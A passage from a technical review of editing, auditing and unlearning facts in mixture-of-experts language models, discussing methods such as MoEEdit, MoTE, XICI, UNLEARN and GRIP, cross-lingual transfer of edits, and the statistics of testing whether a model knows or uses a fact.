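| MoEEdit without the projection | 73–74% | 1.2 |
| MoEEdit | 87–90% | 0.5 |

Similarity on unedited facts was much the same, at 87–90% for MoEEdit, 66–70% for MoTE and 25–31% for fine-tuning. The projection clearly helps, but even without it MoEEdit disturbs routing far less than fine-tuning, so most of its advantage over fine-tuning must come from other parts of the method.

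The MoTE paper's Qwen figures for MoEEdit and fine-tuning match the earlier ones to the second decimal place. Maksimov and colleagues presumably copied them, so the paper isn't an independent check. They do add results for GPT-OSS-20B, on which MoEEdit scored 76–81% and MoTE 69–75%, a much smaller gap than on Qwen.

Routing shift is also a poor guide to edit quality. In the same paper, MoTE replaces about three times as many experts as MoEEdit on Qwen, but scores less than one point lower on efficacy and about four points lower on specificity. This fits the finding in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* that different groups of experts can produce similar outputs.

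The shift also matters for XICI because a shortlist describes how the model routed a question before the edit and rests on small differences in expert use. After fine-tuning has replaced more than half of the experts in a typical layer, the old shortlists for other facts would be close to useless. Even after 1,000 edits with MoEEdit, anyone using them would have to rerun XICI to check that they still held.

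### Where a fact seems to be, and where an edit works

Neither team tested whether its chosen layers were better than others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran this test on a dense model and found that a fact's apparent location is almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the input and then restores the original feed-forward outputs around one layer. They measured how much of the probability lost to the noise came back. In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.5, that layer's tracing effect would be 54%.

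They then edited the same fact at each of nine layers with ROME, a 2022 editor that changes one feed-forward matrix. They gave each edit a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If localisation helped, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

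ROME's high success rate makes this result look more dramatic than it is. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the high scores don't fully account for the finding, because the researchers got similar results with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, which presumably vary more, and with other editors, a second dataset and a second model, GPT2-XL.

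The study also tested tasks closer to tracing, such as amplifying a true fact or erasing it instead of inserting a false one. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. The link was clearest when the model was trained to give the right answer despite the noise, a task that copies the conditions of tracing and has little practical use.

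Their explanation is that one layer can override what an earlier or later layer supplies. Hidden states build up gradually, so an edit can often change the answer without touching the place where the old answer came from. They point out that tracing may still correctly locate the information, because where a fact is stored is a different question from where to edit it.

It is unclear how far this carries over to experts. Hase and colleagues studied whole layers, which process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, location matters in at least one way, because editing an expert the router doesn't pick can't directly change the answer. But the routing record from a single run already identifies the active experts. XICI would have to do better than that record to justify asking the question in dozens of languages.

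### Reaching other languages

Neither MoEEdit nor MoTE has any results outside English. We can still work out what an English edit would need in order to reach another language. Take a single fact edited in English, ignore the projection, and let λ be tiny. Write g and k for the routing weights and keys in English, and g′ and k′ for those in Korean. The share of the intended change that appears in the layer's output for the Korean prompt is

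$$\frac{\sum_n g_n\, g'_n\,(k_n \cdot k'_n)}{\sum_n g_n^2\,\|k_n\|^2}$$

An expert helps carry an edit from one language to another only if both languages use it and it computes similar keys in both. Suppose English uses experts C and A with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while Korean uses C with a weight of 0.4 and otherwise uses only unedited experts. If all keys have length 1 and C's two keys overlap by 0.8, the change in Korean is 0.234/0.606, or about 39%, of the change in English. Whether that is enough to change the answer depends on how strongly the model's output favored the old one.

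An edit to XICI's experts should carry over better to other languages, which is some reason to prefer them. MoEEdit and MoTE edit layers 3 to 7 of Qwen, while XICI skips the first six layers because their routing depends heavily on language. If both ranges are numbered from zero, they overlap only at layers 6 and 7. Most of XICI's experts are therefore in later layers, where languages share more of their routing.

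However, XICI selects experts that get less weight in the languages where the model answers wrongly, so editing them would have the weakest effect in those languages. That may be acceptable when replacing an outdated fact, because the model wasn't giving the outdated answer there anyway. It is a serious drawback if the new fact needs to be available in every language.

Two studies of dense models report edits that did carry over between languages. Chen and colleagues edited the neurons that m-BERT and m-GPT use for a fact in both English and Chinese, and report better results than existing cross-lingual editors. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Tanzania from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma in every language. Cao and colleagues report the same kind of effect with the neurons that MATRICE selects. They also trained models on new facts while updating only the parameters tied to those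 neurons, and found that this helped the models learn the facts and retain more of their existing knowledge.

These results make it plausible that editing shared components in one language would also change the fact in another, but neither study shows how far an edit would spread. Cao and colleagues criticise the earlier work for using only English and Chinese, but they chose their own neurons using all seven of their languages, so success in those languages doesn't show that an edit would reach a new one. An edit might also change unrelated answers, since many of them depend on MATRICE's neurons.

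Bandarkar and colleagues call cross-lingual editing "notoriously challenging". They cite *BMIKE-53* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which studies editing through in-context learning, where the new fact is put in the prompt and the weights don't change. Difficulty with this method suggests that finding the right weights isn't the only problem. A model given the new fact in its prompt still has to connect it to a question in another language and answer in that language.

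### How to test XICI's experts

A direct test would split the languages into two halves, keeping related languages together, and make the same edit to three sets of experts. The first set would be XICI's shortlist for a question, chosen using only one half of the languages. The second would be random experts from the same layers with similar routing weights on that question. The third would be the same number of experts with the highest routing weights. Researchers would then score each edit in the other half of the languages.

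All three edits should use the same new answer and the same limit on the size of the change. They should also succeed about equally often in English. Otherwise, a set could look worse in Korean just because its English edit was weaker. Since editors already reach such high efficacy in English, scores for paraphrases, unrelated questions and other languages would be more informative. An ordinary MoEEdit edit to whole layers would show what is possible without selection.

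XICI's experts are also awkward to edit with current tools. They are scattered, so the editor would have to divide the change among many layers, most of which are deeper than the layers where MoEEdit and MoTE have shown that edits work. If all three sets failed while the MoEEdit edit succeeded, the likely reason would be that the sets were too small or too scattered, and the result would provide little evidence about localisation.

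| Result in the held-out languages | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| XICI's experts do better than both other sets | The comparison between languages identifies useful places to edit |
| All three sets do about equally well | Any active experts can override the old answer, as Hase and colleagues suggest for layers |
| The router's top experts do best | Routing weight is a better guide, and one run can replace dozens |
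| XICI's experts do well only in the languages used to choose them | The shortlist reflects those languages rather than shared recall |

It would help to score the held-out languages in which the model originally answered correctly separately from those in which it didn't. If XICI's selection works against it in the way described above, its edits should succeed mainly in the first group. If they also succeed in the second, the experts must be active enough in those languages for the edit to work, even though the model didn't recall the original fact in them.

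The sets could differ in specificity even if they transfer equally well. The router's top experts probably include generalists, which XICI filters out, so editing them might damage more unrelated answers. XICI could then still be useful for limiting side effects, even if it didn't make the edit more likely to succeed.

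## Using many languages to audit what a model knows

An auditor needs to learn about a fact rather than change it, and may want to find out whether the model knows the fact, whether an attempt to remove it worked, or whether the model is relying on it in a particular reply. Asking in many languages helps with the first two questions, even if the auditor doesn't look at the experts. XICI's shortlists might help with the third, but Bandarkar and colleagues did not test them on new prompts.

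### Does the model know the fact?

An audit in English alone can miss much of what a model knows. The table compares English accuracy with the share of questions the model answered correctly in at least one language, calculated from counts that Bandarkar and colleagues report. The last column corrects for luck, as explained below.

| Model and dataset | Languages | Right in English | Right in at least one language | Corrected for 1% luck |
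|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, ECLeKTic | 12 | 28.5% | 55% | 49% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MultiLoKo | 31 | 42.0% | 63% | 50% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, prehistory | 42 | 54.7% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ECLeKTic | 12 | 21.7% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MultiLoKo | 31 | 33.6% | 56% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prehistory | 42 | 61.3% | 83% | 74% |

The gap on ECLeKTic is unsurprising, because most of its questions come from Wikipedia pages in languages other than English. The gap on MultiLoKo is more interesting, because those questions all come from English pages. GLM answered 42.0% of them correctly in English and 63% in at least one language.

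However, more languages also mean more chances to be lucky. Suppose a model that doesn't know a fact has an independent 1% chance in each language of getting a correct mark, through a good guess or a grading error. Over 42 languages, the chance of at least one correct mark is

$$1 - 0.99^{42} \approx 0.34$$

We can use this to correct the totals. GLM got 28 of the 150 prehistory questions wrong in every language. If lucky guesses hid 34% of the facts it didn't know, those 28 are the remaining 66%, so there were about 43 answers it didn't know. About 15 of the 122 questions it got right in at least one language would then be lucky guesses, which would lower the share it knew from 81% to 72%.

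The 1% rate is an assumption, but a uniform rate can't be much higher. At 2%, the same correction would imply that Qwen knew only 17% of the MultiLoKo answers in any language, although it answered 33.6% correctly in English alone. In practice, the rate will vary between questions, because a question with only three plausible answers is much easier to guess than one that asks for an obscure surname.

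Requiring correct answers in more than one language quickly reduces the problem. This table shows how often a model that doesn't know the fact would still pass, again assuming a 1% chance of a correct answer in each language.

| Languages asked | One correct answer required | Two required | Three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 31 | 27% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 42 | 34% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

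Repeating the question works even better if the errors are independent. If a language counts only when the model answers correctly twice in a row, the 34% falls to 0.4%. But Bandarkar and colleagues ran the models with very little randomness (a temperature of 0.1), so a second attempt will often repeat the first. Auditors should use more randomness or reword the question.

Some errors persist even when a question is repeated in many languages. A model that answers *Homo habilis* to every question about early humans will get the stone-tool question right in many languages without knowing anything about stone tools. An auditor can check for this by asking similar questions that have different answers. To estimate grading errors, the auditor can give the grader the reference answer to a different question and count how often the grader still accepts the model's answer. The correct answers should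 come from unrelated languages, since related ones are not independent evidence.

Asking a question several ways in English can reveal more of what a model knows than asking it in many languages. On MultiLoKo, with eleven English phrasings, GLM answered 58% of the questions correctly at least once, and Qwen answered 65%. Qwen's result is higher than the 56% it reached with 31 languages, and it took about a third as many attempts. After the same correction for luck, the English phrasings do better than the 31 languages for both models, at 54% for GLM and 61% for Qwen. This is probably because the questions are about English pages. For a fact from a Hindi page, an auditor should start with several phrasings in Hindi and then add other languages.

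A model that fails every version may still have the fact stored. If it had a 5% chance of recalling the fact on each attempt, it would fail all 42 attempts about 12% of the time. It might also succeed if it could reason in writing before answering, an option that Bandarkar and colleagues turned off.

### Did an attempt to remove the fact work?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as someone's personal details, while keeping its other abilities. A developer who tests the model only in the language used for unlearning may miss that it can still produce the information in other languages.

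Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether removing facts from a model in one language also removes them in others. They translated questions from TOFU, a dataset of invented facts about fictional authors. Researchers can teach a model these facts, try to remove them, and compare the result with a model that never learned them. The study used English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. Most unlearning methods failed outside the language in which they were applied, and many damaged the model's other abilities. Removal in English generally carried over to other languages better than the reverse.

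The best results came from UNLEARN, an earlier method by the same two researchers. It identifies the directions in the model's weights that training on a set of facts changes, separates out those that other knowledge also depends on, and removes the rest. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Lizzo and Heck give an example with the dense model Llama 3. After they removed the facts in English, the model passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in Hindi's own script. After they removed the facts in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently elsewhere.

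Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because the romanised version passed despite having slightly more translation problems. Bilingual reviewers approved 94.25% of the sampled romanised questions, compared with 96.5% of those in Hindi script.

The forgetting test is fairly weak. It compares the unlearned model with the reference model and counts a p-value above 0.1 as a pass. A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, possibly because it had too few questions. UNLEARN passed in English for three models, with p-values between 0.215 and 0.315, but these results don't show that the unlearned and reference models behave identically.

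Removing the facts in several languages at once worked better. Lizzo and Heck held out one language at a time, unlearned the facts in all the others, and found that forgetting improved in every held-out language. Removing the weight directions shared by all the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing those specific to one language mainly affected that language. This supports XICI's assumption that languages share the parts of a model that recall a fact. However, the facts here came from a short period of extra training, and a model may store what it learned in its main training differently.

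Other studies also find that transfer is incomplete, but they differ on how much occurs. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly affected the language in which it was done, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found more transfer between languages that share a script or family, and an imbalance that depended on how much of each language was in the training data.

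An auditor also needs to know how well the model knew the facts in each language before the removal. In the same study, Gemma-2-9B learned facts in English and, before any unlearning, scored 97 on them in English, 86 in German, 31 in Turkish and 12 in Chinese. A score near zero in Chinese after unlearning would therefore be weak evidence that the removal worked. An auditor can learn more by comparing answers from before and after the removal in the languages where the model originally knew the fact.

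*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) distinguishes the goal of removing knowledge in every language from the goal of removing it in only some. It also argues that tests should check whether the model keeps other facts of the same kind. If a model meant to forget one author's birthplace forgets every author's, testing only that one author would make the removal look successful.

### When unlearning changes the experts

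In a mixture-of-experts model, a fact can also become unavailable because the router stops using the experts that helped recall it. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this shift during the unlearning of hazardous knowledge in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At first, about six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer handled most of the tokens in text on that subject. As unlearning went on, the model used fewer and fewer of its original experts for this text. The unlearning then changed the replacement experts, which had not held the relevant knowledge, and damaged the model's general abilities.

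As with weight edits, changes in earlier layers were enough to cause the shift, so freezing the routers' weights didn't stop it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *GRIP* on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two models used for XICI. They measured the overlap between the experts picked before and after unlearning, using text the model was supposed to retain. Four ordinary unlearning methods reduced the overlap on a cybersecurity task to between 21% and 45%, meaning the routers replaced roughly three to five of the eight experts. Freezing the routers for one of these methods raised the overlap only from 43% to 57%.

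These percentages cover only retained material, so they measure the side effects of unlearning. Zhu and colleagues separately examined the knowledge targeted for removal and concluded that ordinary unlearning leaves some of it in experts that the router no longer picks. Their method, GRIP, restricts changes to the router so that it keeps picking nearly the same experts for retained text. This raised the overlap to at least 94% and left less of the targeted knowledge behind.

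Researchers disagree about how many experts to change. Zhuang and colleagues had the best results when they changed one expert and added a penalty designed to keep the router selecting it. Among models that had forgotten about equally well, general accuracy was 51% after changing one expert, 29% after changing three in different layers, and 26% after changing six, where guessing would give 25%. On that evidence, XICI's shortlists would make poor targets for unlearning, because they contain around 20 experts spread across many layers.

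Zhu and colleagues argue that one expert is too few because knowledge remains in the others. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, agree, and their analysis suggests why changing several might do so much damage. Unlearning usually combines pressure to forget some text with training that protects other text. The gradient that an expert receives is

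$$-\,p_{\text{forget}}\,\bar g_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{retain}}\,\bar g_{\text{retain}}$$

where each p is the share of that text's tokens that use the expert, each g is the average gradient from those tokens, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection.

Suppose an expert processes 20% of the tokens to forget but only 2% of the tokens to retain. If the average gradients are equally large and λ is 1, the pressure to forget is ten times as strong as the protection. Raising λ to 10 would balance the two for this expert, but would overprotect an expert that processes 10% of both. Xie and colleagues' method, TRACE, instead gives more weight to the retained tokens that use the poorly protected experts. It improved general performance by 9% over the strongest competing method, with similar forgetting.

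An auditor can look for signs of failed unlearning by comparing routing records from before and after it. If the model no longer gives the answer and has stopped using most of the experts on the fact's shortlist, unlearning may have sent the question to other experts without changing what the shortlisted ones can do. The auditor can check whether the weights of those experts changed, though a change wouldn't prove that the fact was removed. Changed routing doesn't prove that unlearning failed either, since different groups of experts can produce similar outputs.

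A model can lose an answer in every language and still have the knowledge stored in its weights. XICI's ablations had this effect for 69 questions in GLM. They switched off experts without changing any weights, so the model could answer again once the experts were switched back on. Lizzo and Heck therefore propose three levels of evidence for removal. The first is failure on the original test questions, the second is failure on translations and other rewordings, and the third is resistance to deliberate attempts at recovery. Testing in many languages can strengthen the second level of evidence, but the third still requires trying to recover the answer.

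### Is the model using the fact in a new prompt?

Suppose an auditor has a shortlist of experts for the stone-tool fact and wants to know whether a model is using that fact while it writes something else. Seeing those experts active would not be enough to tell. Each token uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer, so with even routing, any given expert would have a 99.8% chance of being used at least once in a 100-token prompt.

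An expert may also help with several facts. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest this as the reason why switching off another question's shortlist did slightly more damage than switching off random experts. Unusual activity in one expert could therefore point to any of the facts it helps with. A whole shortlist might be more distinctive, which a test could measure with a score such as

$$S = \sum_{e \in \text{shortlist}} \big(\bar g(e) - u_\ell(e)\big)$$

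where the first term is the expert's average routing weight on the new prompt and u is its usual weight in that language. The usual weights should come from varied prompts of similar length, because the short questions in XICI's datasets are not representative of ordinary use.

The test should use one set of languages to select the shortlist and unrelated languages to evaluate the score. It also needs several kinds of prompt to distinguish use of the fact from the effects of related topics and words.

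| Prompt | Does the answer require the fact? |
|---|---|
| What does the name of the species linked to the first stone tools mean? | Yes |
| Which human species first used fire? | No, but the subject is similar |
| How do you pronounce *Homo habilis*? | No, but the name is the same |
| How do I remove a wine stain? | No |

The first prompt doesn't name the species, so the model has to get from stone tools to *Homo habilis* and then to "handy man". Only correct answers should count as examples of use, and even then the model might have linked "handy man" to stone tools directly. If the model fails to give the answer with the shortlisted experts switched off, that would be some evidence that the fact was involved.

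The auditor would set an alarm threshold on one group of prompts that don't require the fact, then measure the false-alarm rate on another. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the second group would need about 300 independent prompts with no false alarms. Most should be about subjects similar to prehistory, because prompts about unrelated subjects, such as wine stains, are easy to tell apart from it. The score should also do better than a simple search for words about prehistory, or there would be little reason to record routing.

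A 1% false-alarm rate could still be far too high for monitoring. If one prompt in 1,000 uses the fact and the score detects 80% of these, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. If an auditor monitored all 381 facts for which XICI found experts in GLM, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, an average prompt would set off nearly four false alarms. A shortlist would be more useful for examining a few suspicious replies than for monitoring everything a model does.

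### Access, cost and the facts that remain out of reach

An outside auditor can ask questions in many languages through an ordinary chat interface, but recording which experts the model uses requires access to the router's outputs. In practice, the auditor has to run an open-weight model or get the developer's cooperation. Switching off experts also requires control over the model as it runs.

Bandarkar and colleagues modified vLLM, a program for running language models, to save the router logits from each layer. To do this, they had to run prompts without batching and stop vLLM from reusing computation when prompts begin with the same text. The runs were still faster than batched runs with the other common software they considered. All their experiments ran on one machine with eight graphics processors, which a well-funded university group could afford.

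Storage is unlikely to be a problem. Qwen's routers produce 6,144 logits per token, or about 12 kilobytes at two bytes each. The 18,646 question-and-language combinations, at an assumed 50 tokens each, would take about 11 gigabytes. The number of runs is a bigger constraint. Asking about 10,000 facts in 42 languages, five times each, would take 2.1 million runs before any ablations.

Translating questions automatically is easier than checking the translations. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest turning any fact into a short question and machine-translating it. They consider small translation mistakes helpful because they give XICI more variation to compare. But these mistakes are harmful when auditing whether a fact has been removed, because a model may fail a badly translated question even though the fact is still in the model. The automatic grader also needs checking. The researchers tuned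 its instructions by inspecting its decisions and saw no sign of worse grading in languages with little training text, but they still assume the grader is less reliable in those languages.

XICI can't examine facts that a model recalls in every language. This is its most serious limit for auditors, who are often looking for firmly established knowledge. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a way to locate and verify such knowledge.

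They also tested only GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their results don't establish that XICI works on the larger open-weight models of 2026. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026), which cites XICI, tested expert deactivation on models of up to 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't answer that question either. A larger model may recall more facts in every language, which would leave fewer for XICI to examine.
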